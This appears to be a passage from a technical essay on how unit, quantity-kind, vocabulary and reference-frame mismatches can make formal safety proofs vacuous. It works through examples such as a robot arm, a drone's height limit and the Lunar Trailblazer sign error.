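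| *lean units* | Type | Yes | Units or dimensions, as the user chooses | Supported for quantities with units |
| Calculus of Allen | Type | Yes | Units | By request, from a checked table |
| Typical solver input | Comment, if anywhere | No | Neither | Before export or by hand |

### What is lost on export to a solver

Proofs in Isabelle or Lean can take a lot of work, so engineers often use automatic tools instead. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and a model checker explores the states that a model can reach. Both usually calculate with plain numbers, so translating a typed specification into their input removes its units.

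Dropping units can be safe once types have been checked. Foster and Wolff prove that, in the Isabelle library, two quantities of the same type are equal exactly when their numbers are equal, and that the same holds for "less than or equal to". The library's automatic proof methods use this result to reduce statements about quantities to statements about numbers. Allen similarly proves that a program that has passed his checker no longer needs its unit tags when it runs.

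Both results assume that every conversion has already been done. In the Isabelle library, the limit of 250 mm/s is represented by the number 0.25, so removing the type gives v ≤ 0.25. In Allen's language, the same limit is represented by 250, and the conversion that the checker requires leaves a division by 1,000 in the program. If an export tool copied the 250 from the source text and dropped the unit, it would recreate the vacuous proof about the robot arm, even though the specification had passed a unit check.

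Nothing protects a correctly exported file from unit errors introduced by later changes. An engineer who adds a constraint by hand has to know which unit each variable uses. Combining two correct files can also introduce an error, for example if the model of the arm uses metres and the model of a conveyor belt uses millimetres for the same distance.

Tools that accept only whole numbers create a further problem because the export has to scale the values. Suppose the export stores speeds in millimetres per second and times in milliseconds. An arm that retreats from a person at 250 mm/s for two seconds covers 500 mm. The tool calculates 250 × 2,000 = 500,000, which is the right distance in micrometres. If a rule requires the arm to retreat by at least one metre and the export has stored this as 1,000 mm, a tool without a unit checker to reject the comparison will compare 500,000 with 1,000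 and accept an arm that has moved only half the required distance.

The solver's results also have no units. A violation at v = 0.3 means the arm is moving at 0.3 m/s, which is over the limit. An engineer who assumes the model uses millimetres per second will think the arm is barely moving, and may relax the rule as too strict.

Kennedy's scaling theorem suggests an easy test for some of these faults. A team can export the same problem twice, once in metres and once in millimetres, and check that the verdicts agree. A correct export of the robot arm's rule gives v ≤ 0.25 in the first file and v ≤ 250 in the second. If the export copies 250 into both files, the proof succeeds in metres, but in millimetres the solver finds an arm that moves too fast. The test cannot detect a wrong factor that is the same in both files, such as a degree defined as twice its proper size.

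## Quantities with the same dimension and different meanings

A robot that tightens bolts applies torque, or turning force, and uses energy. Torque is force multiplied by the length of a lever arm, and energy is force multiplied by the distance moved. Both have the dimension mass × length² / time², so a checker that compares only dimensions or base units accepts either one in place of the other. To catch the error, it must also compare the kinds of quantity.

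### Kinds of quantity

The standard definition of a kind of quantity comes from the third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the reference dictionary of measurement science published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The entry, JCGM's *kind of quantity*, defines a kind as an "aspect common to mutually comparable quantities". Diameter, circumference and wavelength belong to the kind length, while heat, kinetic energy and potential energy belong to the kind energy. Quantities of the same kind always have the same dimension, but the reverse is not always true. In the entry's example, energy and moment of force (torque) have the same dimension but differ in kind "by convention".

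The entry also describes the division into kinds as "to some extent arbitrary". Flater (2019) gives a reason in *Defining 'kind of quantity'*. To add a wavelength to a radius, somebody must first treat both simply as lengths, and so decide that the difference between them doesn't matter. Whether that is appropriate depends on the use, not on the quantities. Two teams can therefore divide the same variables into kinds differently without either being wrong. The definition is under review, and a new draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) was open for public comment until July.

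### What goes wrong in a specification

Suppose a specification says that the robot may put at most 10 joules of energy into a bolt per turn, written as w ≤ 10, but w in the model is the torque in newton-metres. Energy is torque multiplied by the angle in radians, so a torque of 10 N·m delivers about 63 J over one full turn. The proved bound therefore allows more than six times the intended energy. Some libraries also conflate the two quantities. For example, the robotics library WPILib defines the newton-metre of torque as one joule.

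Hertz and becquerels both reduce to "per second". A hertz is one cycle per second of a periodic process, and a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. A rule might limit the activity of a leak to 1,000 Bq, while the variable in the model is the radiation detector's sampling rate, a steady 100 Hz. The proof would then succeed however bad the leak was. Angular velocity, in radians per second, also reduces to "per second", and NIST's *SP 330*, the US text of the official SI brochure, warns that confusing it with frequency can cause an error of a factor of 2π. If the model worked in hertz, a rule meant to limit a shaft to 50 radians per second would allow 314.

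Grays and sieverts are both joules per kilogram. The gray measures the radiation energy a body absorbs. The sievert measures this energy multiplied by a quality factor for biological harm, which is 1 for X-rays and usually 20 for alpha particles. A limit of 20 millisieverts, checked against a model in milligrays, would allow 400 millisieverts of alpha radiation, and a test with X-rays would not reveal the error. According to NIST, metrologists gave these units and the becquerel their own names because such mistakes could endanger health. The names help human readers, but a program that reduces both units to m²/s² before comparing them loses the distinction. The named types in Foster and Wolff's Isabelle library do not preserve it either, because they are only synonyms for dimensions.

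An aircraft's airspeed is its speed relative to the air, while its ground speed is relative to the ground. If a rule requires an airspeed of at least 60 m/s but the model's variable is ground speed, a proof that the model satisfies the rule still allows an airspeed of 45 m/s in a 15 m/s tailwind, which may be too slow to stay in the air. Similarly, gauge pressure is measured relative to the surrounding air pressure, and absolute pressure relative to a vacuum. If a tank has a limit of 300 kPa absolute and the model applies that limit to gauge pressure, the real tank may reach about 401 kPa absolute.

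Only one of these mix-ups, between hertz and radians per second, can be corrected with a fixed factor. Hertz and becquerels have no conversion, and converting between the other pairs requires information that the number does not contain, such as the angle turned, the type of radiation, the wind or the air pressure. Exporting the problem in two sets of units catches a lost conversion but none of these mix-ups, because both quantities in each pair scale in the same way.

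### Points and differences

Confusing gauge pressure with absolute pressure puts zero in the wrong place. The same thing can happen with temperatures. The Celsius scale has its zero at 273.15 K, so 20 °C is 293.15 K, but a rise of 5 °C is a rise of 5 K. A temperature is a point on a scale and a rise is the difference between two points, and they follow different rules:

- A point minus a point is a difference.
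- A point plus or minus a difference is a point.
- Differences follow the ordinary rules for addition, subtraction and multiplication.
- The sum of two points has no meaning, and neither does a multiple of a point or a difference minus a point.

Mathematicians call a structure with these rules an affine space. The sum of two points has no meaning because it depends on where the scale starts. For example, adding two temperatures of 20 °C gives 40 °C if the sum is done in degrees Celsius, but in kelvins it gives 293.15 + 293.15 = 586.3 K, which is 313.15 °C.

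More generally, suppose moving the zero adds c to the number for every point. A weighted sum ax + by of two points then changes by (a + b)c. A point should change by c and a difference should not change, so the result is a point if a + b = 1, a difference if a + b = 0, and otherwise neither. The average of two points has weights of ½ and ½, so it is a point. A checker that forbids adding points will still reject (x + y)/2, so the programmer has to write x + (y − x)/2 instead.

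Some laws of physics multiply a temperature, but the temperature must be measured from absolute zero. Heating a sealed gas from 10 °C to 20 °C raises its pressure by only about 3.5%, even though the Celsius reading doubles. If temperatures and temperature differences have separate types, a programmer would first subtract absolute zero from the temperature to get a difference, which the rules allow to be multiplied.

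In a specification, treating a difference as a point can produce a false proof. If a rule says that a battery may warm by at most 5 °C while charging, and a tool converts the 5 °C as a point, the limit becomes a rise of 278.15 K, which almost any controller would satisfy. The opposite mistake causes a false alarm. If a maximum temperature of 60 °C is converted as a difference, it becomes 60 K, or about −213 °C, and every realistic state violates it. Separate types would prevent both errors, and could also have allowed the harmless mixture of kelvins and degrees Celsius that Danish and colleagues' checker flagged in a weather model.

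The international standard for quantities, ISO/IEC 80000, does not systematically distinguish quantities that have the same dimension but different meanings. *International System of Quantities (ISQ)* (mpusz, 2024) notes that the standard lists height, depth and altitude as one quantity, although the difference between two altitudes is a height and their sum is meaningless. The C++ library mp-units, written by mpusz, had not solved this problem either, and at the time still classed the difference as an altitude.

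The standard also describes widths as non-negative, but subtracting one width from another can give a negative number. Suppose a model computes a robot's clearance as the width of a doorway minus the width of the robot, and labels the result a width. If an export tool adds the assumption that all widths are non-negative, the solver will exclude every case where the robot is too wide and prove that it always fits.

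### Angles, ratios and counts

An angle in radians is the length of an arc divided by its radius, so the lengths cancel and every exponent in its dimension is zero. Ratios such as the refractive index, and counts such as the number of people in a room, also have all exponents zero. Metrologists say these quantities have dimension one. A dimensional check accepts any of them in place of any other. *The Problem with 'Dimensionless Quantities'* (Hall, 2022) lists their shared unit among the ambiguities that make it hard for systems to exchange data.

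Probabilities also have dimension one. If a rule limits the probability of a collision to 1 percent and somebody writes it as p ≤ 1, the proof is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Kennedy's rule that a number without a unit is dimensionless does not catch this error. Similarly, a checker that treats angles as pure numbers accepts θ ≤ 45 for a joint angle. If the author meant degrees and the model uses radians, the limit is more than seven full turns.

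Some scientists have campaigned for years to give angle its own dimension, with the radian as its unit. A dimensional check could then distinguish radians per second from hertz, and torque from energy if torque were in newton-metres per radian. The C++ library Boost.Units already works this way. Schabel (2022) defends the choice by pointing out that torque must be multiplied by an angle to give energy, so the unit of torque should contain "per radian".

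If angle has its own dimension, familiar formulas no longer type-check. The length of an arc is its radius times its angle, s = rθ, but rθ would now be a length multiplied by an angle, so the formula becomes s = rθ/(1 rad). The formula for the speed of a point on a wheel needs the same correction. The sine function takes a pure number, so sin θ becomes sin(θ/1 rad). The usual definition of torque, force times lever arm, also needs an extra factor to supply the "per radian" that torque's unit would now include.

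The SI sets the radian equal to 1, which NIST describes as long-established practice across the sciences. The radian belonged to a separate class of "supplementary" units until the SI abolished that class in 1995. The first version of mp-units made angle a base dimension for everyone. Mat (2024) explained on a C++ mailing list that the developers dropped this because a C++ standard should follow the SI and ISO 80000 by default. They kept angle as a separate dimension in an experimental extension, and mpusz still lists angle among the additions to the standard that could make programs safer.

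The case for an angular dimension is stronger in software than on paper, because a compiler can keep track of the extra factors. But it would not help with grays and sieverts, or with ratios and counts. It also creates a new mismatch when a specification states torque in newton-metres and the model uses newton-metres per radian. A checker will reject the comparison, even though it is physically correct, until somebody writes a conversion.

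### Named types and hierarchies

A checker can distinguish kinds of quantity without new dimensions if it keeps their names. McKeever, in *Torque not Work, Representing Kinds of Quantities*, proposes types that record how a quantity was built instead of reducing it to exponents. In his system, a work variable has the type "joule" and a torque variable the type "newton_metre". If a program adds the two, the checker rejects the sum because the names differ, even though the exponents are the same. It can also distinguish radians from other dimensionless quantities.

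Multiplication is harder, because a force times a length could be either work or torque. McKeever lets the programmer require a particular form, so that newtons times metres counts as torque and metres times newtons does not. The two products are numerically equal, so the order serves only as a label. Work and torque do differ mathematically when force and position are vectors, because torque is their cross product, which is a vector, whereas work is a scalar product, which is a number. A model that stores only magnitudes lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

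Separate types can also be too strict. Postal rules often limit the sum of a parcel's dimensions, but a checker that treated width and height as unrelated types would reject the addition. mp-units' *Systems of Quantities* solves this with a hierarchy. Each kind is a tree, and the tree for length has branches for width, height, path length and others. When a program adds two quantities, the compiler gives the result the type of their nearest common ancestor.

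Suppose a parcel is 0.4 m wide and 0.3 m high. Width and height have length as their common ancestor in the hierarchy, so their sum is a length of 0.7 m, which the program can compare with a limit of 1 m. If the program adds a torque of 10 N·m to an energy of 10 J, a dimensional check accepts the sum and returns 20, because both quantities have the exponents (1, 2, −2) for mass, length and time. Torque and energy have no common ancestor in the hierarchy, so the compiler rejects the sum.

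The tree also determines how quantities convert. A width converts to a length automatically because every width is a length. Converting a length to a width requires an explicit conversion, and converting a height to a width requires a cast, an instruction that overrides the usual rule.

| Expression | Dimensions only | Separate named types | Hierarchy of kinds | Types for points and differences |
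|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque + energy | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Width + height | Accepted | Rejected if each has its own type | Accepted as a length | Accepted |
| 20 °C + 20 °C, as temperatures | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A ratio in place of an angle | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected if angle is its own kind | Accepted |

The last column catches a different error from the others, so a library needs it as well as kinds. *Quantities and units library*, a 2026 proposal for the C++ standard library, covers both. But it leaves the systems of quantities to later proposals, and the trees in those systems are hard to get right.

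The official standards often do not specify how quantities of one kind relate to each other, so each library needs its own rules. In the energy tree that mpusz published in 2024, internal energy was a type of enthalpy (internal energy plus pressure times volume). In the library's documentation, enthalpy is a type of internal energy. A program that uses one in place of the other without an explicit conversion would compile under one tree but not the other. Electrical power presents a similar problem. If active and apparent power are separate kinds, the compiler rejects the standard formula that relates them, but if they share a tree, it accepts meaningless sums.

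Users can also misread a tree. Mpusz describes programmers who give the three sides of a box the types length, width and height and expect the compiler to keep them apart. But a width is a length, so the compiler will accept it as the box's length. mp-units' *Quantity Specifications* shows that a plain "40 m" can be used as a width, a height or a radius. A limit copied from a data sheet with its unit but not its kind would therefore pass the compiler's check.

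### Casts written by habit

Dividing quantities into finer kinds requires more conversions between them. A programmer who has to write casts all day may start to add one whenever the compiler reports a mismatch, and a cast added by habit disables the check just where quantities with different meanings are combined. Finer kinds also make the compiler reject harmless code more often, so programmers will pay less attention to the rare mismatch that is a real mistake.

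Defenders of kinds can reply that an auditor can search a program for every cast, but not for every place where somebody silently used a torque as an energy. A hierarchy also needs fewer casts than separate types do, because it requires none for sums within a kind or conversions towards the root. McKeever admits that the labels take a lot of work at first, but expects them to change little as a program evolves and to take about as much effort as ordinary unit labels.

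A better solution is to replace the cast with a function that requires the missing information. Hydraulic engineers express pressure as "head", the height of a column of liquid, and 2 m of mercury exerts as much pressure as about 27 m of water. The mp-units documentation makes fluid head and water head separate kinds, with a conversion function that requires the liquid's density relative to water. The same approach would work for grays and sieverts, with the quality factor as the extra input, or for airspeed and ground speed, with the wind. A programmer has to supply some value to call such a function. However, mp-units still lets a programmer bypass the function by converting both heads to plain heights and adding those.

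The documentation advises against creating separate kinds for quantities that differ only in wording and not in physics. That limit seems sensible, because those distinctions are the most likely to produce casts that nobody thinks about. Using kinds should also take less work in a safety proof than in a whole program. A specification and its model may share only a few dozen variables, so a team can give each one a kind and have a second person review every cast between them.

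## Machine-readable vocabularies of units and quantities

A unit type protects only the code that a single checker reads. A specification and a world model often come from two teams who use different languages and may use the same label with different meanings. For example, a "ton" can be 1,000 kg, an American short ton of about 907 kg or a British long ton of about 1,016 kg. A tool that compares only the word "ton" in two files will not detect the difference.

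A vocabulary of units is a published system that gives each unit an identifier and a definition that software can use. If a specification and its model cite the same identifier, they refer to the same unit. If they cite different identifiers, software can look up both definitions and either convert between the units or report that no conversion exists.

### UCUM

The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) is a grammar for writing unit codes. According to UCUM's website, the medical data standards HL7 and DICOM have adopted it. *The Unified Code for Units of Measure* (Schadow and McDonald, 2024) explains that older standards for unit symbols were ambiguous, so that "cd" could mean a candela or a hundredth of a day, and "PEV" a petavolt or a picoelectronvolt. One American standard had no way to specify which of three kinds of pound was meant, although American medicine used two of them.

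A UCUM code has a few simple parts:

- An atom is the symbol of a single unit, such as m, s or g. Customary units have square brackets, as in [lbf_av] for the pound of force.
- A prefix such as k (kilo) can precede a metric atom.
- A full stop multiplies, a slash divides, and a number directly after a unit is its exponent. An acceleration is in m/s2.

Software evaluates a code from left to right, so kg/m.s means kilograms per metre, multiplied by seconds, rather than kg/(m·s), the unit of viscosity. A period means multiplication, so the code 2.5 means 2 × 5, which is 10.

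Every ordinary UCUM code reduces to a number and a list of exponents of seven base units. Two codes are equal if both the number and the exponents match, and convertible if the exponents match. A program that claims full UCUM conformance must recognise that N.s and kg.m/s are equal. A program with limited conformance may compare only the text and reject the pair, which is inconvenient but cannot make a false proof succeed.

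### QUDT

QUDT (Quantity, Unit, Dimension and Type) is an ontology, a formal description of a subject's concepts and the relations between them. Each unit has an entry that links it to the kinds of quantity it can measure, its dimension and its conversion factor to SI units. Units that share a name have separate entries. For example, a "day" may be a mean solar day, a sidereal day (one rotation of the Earth relative to the stars, about four minutes shorter) or exactly 86,400 seconds.

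Anyone can write a UCUM code for a new combination of units, whereas QUDT needs somebody to create an entry for it. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for communication between industrial machines, describes UCUM's coverage as unlimited (*C.1 UCUM syntax reference*) and QUDT's as around 1,750 units and 880 quantity kinds (*C.2 QUDT syntax reference*). However, a QUDT entry can hold information that doesn't fit in a UCUM code.

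QUDT's entry for the pound of force, *unit:LB_F*, links to the quantity kind "force" and to the dimension vector A0E0L1I0M1H0T-2D0. Each letter stands for a base dimension and the number after it is the exponent, so L1, M1 and T-2 mean length times mass divided by time squared. (A, E, I and H stand for amount of substance, electric current, luminous intensity and temperature, and D marks dimensionless quantities.) The entry also lists the unit's codes in other systems, including UCUM and the dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These links let software match two files that use different vocabularies.

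### An impulse in pound-seconds

Suppose a file from a ground program like Mars Climate Orbiter's reports an impulse of 2 pound-seconds, and the navigation software needs newton-seconds. The two vocabularies could encode the value as follows:

| Part of the record | UCUM | QUDT |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 2 |
| Unit | [lbf_av].s | unit:LB_F and unit:SEC, each with exponent 1 |
| Dimension | Mass 1, length 1, time −1 | A0E0L1I0M1H0T-1D0 |
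| Kind of quantity | No place for it | Impulse |

With UCUM, software derives the conversion factor from definitions:

1. A pound of force is the weight of a one-pound mass at standard gravity, as NIST's *Pound-force/lbf* defines it. One pound is 453.59237 g and standard gravity is 9.80665 m/s², so their product is about 4,448.22 g·m/s².
2. Multiplying by one second gives 4,448.22 g·m/s for the pound-second.
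3. A newton-second is 1,000 g·m/s, because UCUM's base unit of mass is the gram.
4. The exponents agree, so the units are convertible. The factor is 4,448.22 / 1,000, or about 4.448, and the impulse is 8.896 newton-seconds.

QUDT stores a multiplier for converting each unit to SI units. If units 1 and 2 have multipliers N₁ and N₂, the factor for converting from unit 1 to unit 2 is N₁/N₂. The pound-force has a multiplier of about 4.448, and the second and the newton-second both have a multiplier of 1, so the factor for converting pound-force seconds to newton-seconds is about 4.448.

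The codes also distinguish pound-force from pound-mass. If a programmer wrote [lb_av].s, using the code for mass, its dimensional exponents would not match those of a newton-second, so the software would not convert it.

Such a code could have saved the orbiter only if it matched the units the program used. The interface specification already required newton-seconds. If a programmer had copied N.s from the specification into the file's header while the program still calculated in pound-seconds, the navigation software would still have misread the values. The label is more reliable if software generates it from the unit type of the variable that holds the number.

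### ISO/IEC 80000 and the SI Reference Point

Software can look up the factor that converts pounds-force to newtons, 4.448, but the meaning of "impulse" comes from a definition written for human readers. The main collection of such definitions is ISO/IEC 80000, which has separate parts for fields such as mechanics and thermodynamics and defines each quantity in prose, often with an equation. Impulse, for example, is the integral of force over time.

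Somebody has to encode the definitions in ISO/IEC 80000 before a program can use them. The mp-units documentation describes this C++ library as probably the first open-source one to model the standard's full set of quantities. Encoding requires choices that the standard's text leaves open, which is evident in the library's two different trees for enthalpy and internal energy. Two teams can therefore both follow the standard and produce incompatible software.

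The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which maintains the SI, is producing its own official digital version of the system. BIPM's *Version bêta du Point de référence du SI* (2024) presents the SI Reference Point, a set of tools covering units, prefixes, constants, quantities and the formal decisions behind the SI. Users can download each collection or query it through a programming interface. In slides on an early prototype, BIPM (2023) had proposed replacing the units written as text in its database of laboratories' measurement capabilities with permanent identifiers for units and prefixes such as "watt" and "milli".

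According to *SI Reference Point Status* (Meynadier, 2025), the BIPM wants to prepare its documents for level 3 and above on a scale that runs from level 0 (paper) to level 5 (content that machines can control). At level 3, software can read and execute the documents. The Reference Point's content comes mainly from the SI Brochure, according to slides from a 2024 talk at BCS, the British professional body for computing. It is therefore a natural authority for the newton-second, but a project that also has to identify pound-seconds will need UCUM or QUDT. The slides describe the Reference Point as a complement to such vocabularies.

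### Where the codes mislead

Some computer systems ignore the difference between capital and small letters, so UCUM has a second set of codes for them. In the ordinary set, "Mg" is a megagram, which is a tonne. In the case-insensitive set, "Mg" is a milligram, because M stands for milli and mega is MA. If a file doesn't specify which set it uses, "Mg" could validly mean either unit, and the two differ by a factor of a billion.

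Converting logarithmic units such as decibels, or temperatures in degrees Celsius, takes more than multiplying by a factor. UCUM defines such a "special unit" with an ordinary unit u, a function f and its inverse, and a scale factor α. A quantity m then has the value f(m/u)/α. For a decibel of power, f is the logarithm to base 10 and α is 0.1, so a power 100 times the reference u is 2/0.1 = 20 decibels.

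For degrees Celsius, f subtracts 273.15 and its inverse adds it back. This offset is correct for a temperature but wrong for a rise in temperature, so an author who limits how much a battery may warm has to write the limit in kelvins.

QUDT relies on multipliers to convert units, which caused trouble with pH, the logarithmic scale of acidity. The pH entry in a 2022 release included a note that conversion needed a logarithm and that the editors were unsure of the dimension.

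Some medical units have no meaning apart from a particular substance or test. An international unit of vitamin D is 0.025 micrograms, while one of vitamin A is 0.3 micrograms of retinol. UCUM classes these units as arbitrary and does not allow conversion to any other unit. Before version 1.7, it treated them all as dimensionless, so software could convert one test's units into another's. The international unit still has the same code for every substance, so comparing unit codes will not reveal that a specification limits vitamin D while the model's variable is a dose of vitamin A.

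UCUM distinguishes the International Table calorie, cal_IT, from the thermochemical calorie, cal_th. They differ by less than 0.1%, so confusing the two rarely matters. The "Calorie" on a food label is 1,000 times larger, and an author who picks a code by its name could easily miss that.

**Angles, moles and torque.** UCUM and QUDT choose different base dimensions, so a check of dimensions can give different verdicts on the same comparison:

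| Comparison | UCUM | QUDT's dimension vector |
|---|---|---|
| Radians per second with hertz | Rejected | Accepted |
| Moles with a number of particles | Accepted, with a conversion | Rejected |
| Torque in newton-metres with energy in joules | Accepted | Accepted |

UCUM makes the radian a base unit to separate angular velocity from frequency, so a unit check catches the factor of 2π error from confusing them. It leaves the mole out of its base units because a mole is only a very large count. QUDT's dimension vector has an exponent for amount of substance but none for angle. A team that moves a specification from one vocabulary to the other may therefore lose a check without noticing.

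Torque and energy have the same dimension exponents in both UCUM and QUDT, so the exponents alone cannot distinguish them. In UCUM, N.m and J are equal codes, so a fully conformant program must treat them as the same unit. A tool that uses QUDT can tell the two quantities apart by their quantity kinds, but only if it compares kinds as well as exponents.

The IEC's dictionary has separate codes for *pound-force foot* and *foot pound-force*, which engineers generally use for torque and energy respectively. However, the two entries give nearly identical definitions, the product of a pound of force and a foot. The second entry adds a conversion to joules, but the conversion uses the symbol lbf·ft, which is the first entry's short name. Someone who searches for that symbol could pick either code.

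### Errors in the vocabularies

Engineers who adopt a vocabulary rely on its entries being accurate. The QUDT entry for the pound of force, in version 3.1.8 from November 2025, has a multiplier of 4.44822181. The exact figure in IEC's *pound-force* is 4.44822162. The difference, about 45 parts in a billion, is too small to endanger a spacecraft, but it can matter in a proof assistant, where numbers must match exactly to count as equal. A table that contained both values would also fail Allen's consistency check for conversion factors.

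If a unit contains the pound-force, its conversion factor depends on the value used for the pound-force. In a 2024 copy of QUDT, *Pound Force per Square Inch Second*, the unit for pound-force per square inch per second, had a multiplier of 6,894.75789. This matches a pound-force rounded to 4.448222 N, which SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, had already used for its *PoundForce* in 2001. In a later copy of QUDT, *unit:LB_F-PER-IN2-SEC* has a multiplier of 6,894.75729, which matches the exact value. But QUDT's *unit:LB_F-SEC-PER-IN2*, for pound-force seconds per square inch, has 6,894.75760, which matches neither, so QUDT has used at least three values for the pound-force.

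UCUM has also had to correct its tables. Version 1.6 carried a notice of important corrections on its title page because a text conversion had corrupted exponents in some definitions. A wrong exponent is much worse than a wrong eighth digit because it changes a unit's dimension.

The broadest check of unit ontologies is *Comparison and Evaluation of Ontologies for Units of Measurement* (Keil and Schindler, 2019), which examined eight well-known ontologies and the relevant parts of Wikidata. Keil and Schindler ran scripts to find likely errors, reviewed the results by hand and reported the problems to the maintainers, who released corrected versions in three cases. All these ontologies may have changed since, so the study is a poor guide to which one is best today. However, a team can still run similar scripts on the few dozen units that its own specification uses.

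Unit ontologies can be hard to reuse even when they contain no errors. In *Use Cases and Suitability Metrics for Unit Ontologies*, Steinberg, Schindler and Keil (2016) argued that each ontology suits only some uses, so a project has to work out its needs before choosing one. Schindler and Keil also tried to use existing unit ontologies in a system for managing scientific data, and reported in *Building Ontologies for Reuse* that poor design often hindered or prevented reuse.

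An identifier normally stays the same when its entry is corrected. If two teams downloaded different releases, they can both cite unit:LB_F and calculate with slightly different factors. A proof should therefore record the version of the vocabulary as well as the identifier.

### What an identifier leaves open

A unit identifier fixes the scale of a number, and a vocabulary with quantity kinds can also specify what sort of quantity the number represents. QUDT includes quantity kinds but doesn't identify one for every unit. For example, QUDT's *Pound Mass Square Foot per Cubic Inch Pound Force Second* (2026) gives the quantity kind as "Unknown".

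A scale and a kind of quantity don't identify the object that a value describes. A record of 2 pound-seconds of impulse could describe any thruster, in any direction, at any time. It also doesn't show how someone obtained the number. Mars Climate Orbiter's onboard computer and the program on the ground both calculated the impulse of the thruster firings, so a record might also need to name its source.

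People often try to add details about the quantity to the unit. UCUM lets them write a comment in curly brackets, as in kPa{gauge} for gauge pressure and kPa{abs} for absolute pressure. The comments have no formal meaning, and a fully conformant program must discard them, so it treats the two codes as equal. Schadow and McDonald allowed comments because they expected users to reject a code without them. The brackets keep these details separate from the unit itself, but a specification's author may believe that a tool is checking a distinction it ignores.

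This information fits better in a separate record that connects the quantity to an object. In the schema of QUDT (2026), a quantity becomes a property once somebody associates it with a particular thing. In the long term, the BIPM wants its digital framework to describe the system being measured, the measurement method, and the data and software behind the result. Two teams could then compare much more than their units. They would still have to agree on what each record should include, since a height of 3 metres has the same unit and quantity kind whether it is measured up from the floor or down from the ceiling.

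## Reference frames, axes and sign conventions

A coordinate such as z = 3 m has no meaning until someone states where z is zero and in which direction it increases. A reference frame supplies both through its origin, the point whose coordinates are all zero, and its axes, which give the directions of x, y and z. A specification and its model can use different frames even when the unit, quantity kind and vocabulary identifier are all correct.

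### A height limit for a drone

In a hypothetical example, a rule limits a drone to 120 m above its take-off point. The safety engineer assumes z points up and writes z ≤ 120. The world model uses north-east-down axes, in which x points north, y east and z down. A drone 500 m above the take-off point has z = −500 in the model, which is less than 120, so the verifier accepts that position. The formula forbids only positions more than 120 m below the take-off point, and the proof succeeds for any controller.

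With units, the outcome depended on which side used the larger one. With a reversed vertical axis it makes no difference which side has z pointing down:

| Intended rule | As written | Direction of z in the model | Rule in the proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height at most 120 m | z ≤ 120 | Down | Height at least −120 m | False proof |
| Height at most 120 m | z ≥ −120 | Up | Height at least −120 m | False proof |
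| Height at least 30 m | z ≥ 30 | Down | Height at most −30 m | False alarm |
| Height at least 30 m | z ≤ −30 | Up | Height at most −30 m | False alarm |

If the vertical axis is reversed, a drone that stays above the ground will always satisfy a maximum height limit and never satisfy a minimum one. A specification with both limits therefore has some protection, because the minimum height check will fail and somebody will look for the reason.

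A sign error on a sideways axis is harder to notice. Suppose a robot must not go more than 2 m left of its starting point because there is a wall beyond, and the rule is y ≤ 2 with y pointing left. If y points right in the model, the verifier proves only that the robot never goes more than 2 m to the right. Because the robot can reach both sides, the proof is not trivial and the rule still excludes some controllers, but it doesn't keep the robot away from the wall.

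### Why unit checks miss a reversed sign

Multiplying a length by −1 gives another length in the same unit, so checking units won't reveal a sign error. Kennedy's scaling theorem doesn't rule out the error either, because it doesn't fix the constant factor in a formula, and that factor can be negative. Exporting the drone problem in both metres and millimetres doesn't help, since −500 is less than 120 and −500,000 is less than 120,000. Even a checker for kinds of quantity will miss the error if it follows ISO/IEC 80000, which treats height, depth and altitude as one quantity.

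A sign error of this sort contributed to the loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon. It launched on 26 February 2025 and stopped communicating the next day. NPR (2026), which obtained the review board's findings through a Freedom of Information request, reported that the $72 million probe's software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces the pointing fault to the gimbals, the pivots that turn the panels. The interface control document defined a positive angle as a clockwise turn, and a ground test confirmed that the hardware behaved that way. In the pointing commands, however, a positive angle meant a counter-clockwise turn, because engineers had defined each gimbal's axis as pointing away from the spacecraft when it should have pointed into it. By the right-hand rule,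 when the right thumb points along an axis, the curled fingers show the direction of positive rotation, so reversing the axis reverses the turn. A command meant to turn a panel by 90 degrees therefore leaves it 180 degrees from its target.

Engineers had used the same wrong axes to calculate the panels' target angles, which they then hard-coded in the software. The targets therefore agreed with the axis definitions, and comparing the two would not have revealed the error. In the ground test, the two panels turned in opposite directions, which hinted at the problem. Someone recorded this but closed the matter with a note that the flight software's commands allowed for it.

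The board said an end-to-end test, with the final software commanding the real panels, should have caught the error, but the project never completed one. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, had made the same mistake on Janus, a cancelled mission whose hardware is in storage. The board blamed other faults besides the sign error. A wrong voltage threshold kept triggering resets, and each reset restored the bad pointing because the team had corrected the panels without updating the stored settings. The radio also started up misconfigured. The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these faults, given enough time.

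### Height reference levels

Two teams can agree that z points up but disagree about where it is zero. If a drone takes off from a hill 80 m above a valley, a height of 120 m above the take-off point is 200 m above the valley floor. If a rule limits height above the ground but the model measures height from the take-off point, the check would allow the drone to fly 80 m too high over the valley. The error varies with the terrain, so no fixed correction can remove it.

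Countries often measure heights from sea level, but they do not all use the same sea level. In 2003, Germany and Switzerland began building a bridge between two towns, both called Laufenburg, working from both banks. The last scheduled inspection found that the two parts differed in height by about half a metre, according to Marine Digital's *Measure twice and cut once*, which attributes the mistake to sea level.

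A correction for a difference in reference level can have the wrong sign. If two zero levels differ by d, correcting in the wrong direction gives an error of 2d, twice the error from not correcting.

### Transforms as typed maps

A transform converts coordinates from one frame to another. If frames A and B use the same unit of length, a transform from A to B has the form

p_B = R·p_A + t

where p_A holds a point's coordinates in A, p_B holds its coordinates in B, R is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix, and t is the position of A's origin in B. A displacement, such as "2 m north", needs only the rotation, because moving the origin doesn't change the difference between two points.

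A checker can give this transform the type A → B. It then accepts the transform only on coordinates in A and labels the result as coordinates in B. Two transforms combine only when the first one's output frame is the second one's input frame, so A → B followed by B → C gives A → C, while A → B followed by C → D is an error.

In the drone example, the safety engineer's frame might have x pointing east, y north and z up. The transform to the model's frame would turn (x, y, z) into (y, x, −z). With frame types, the checker would reject z ≤ 120 on the model's z until somebody applied the transform. The rule would then become −z ≤ 120, which a drone at 500 m violates.

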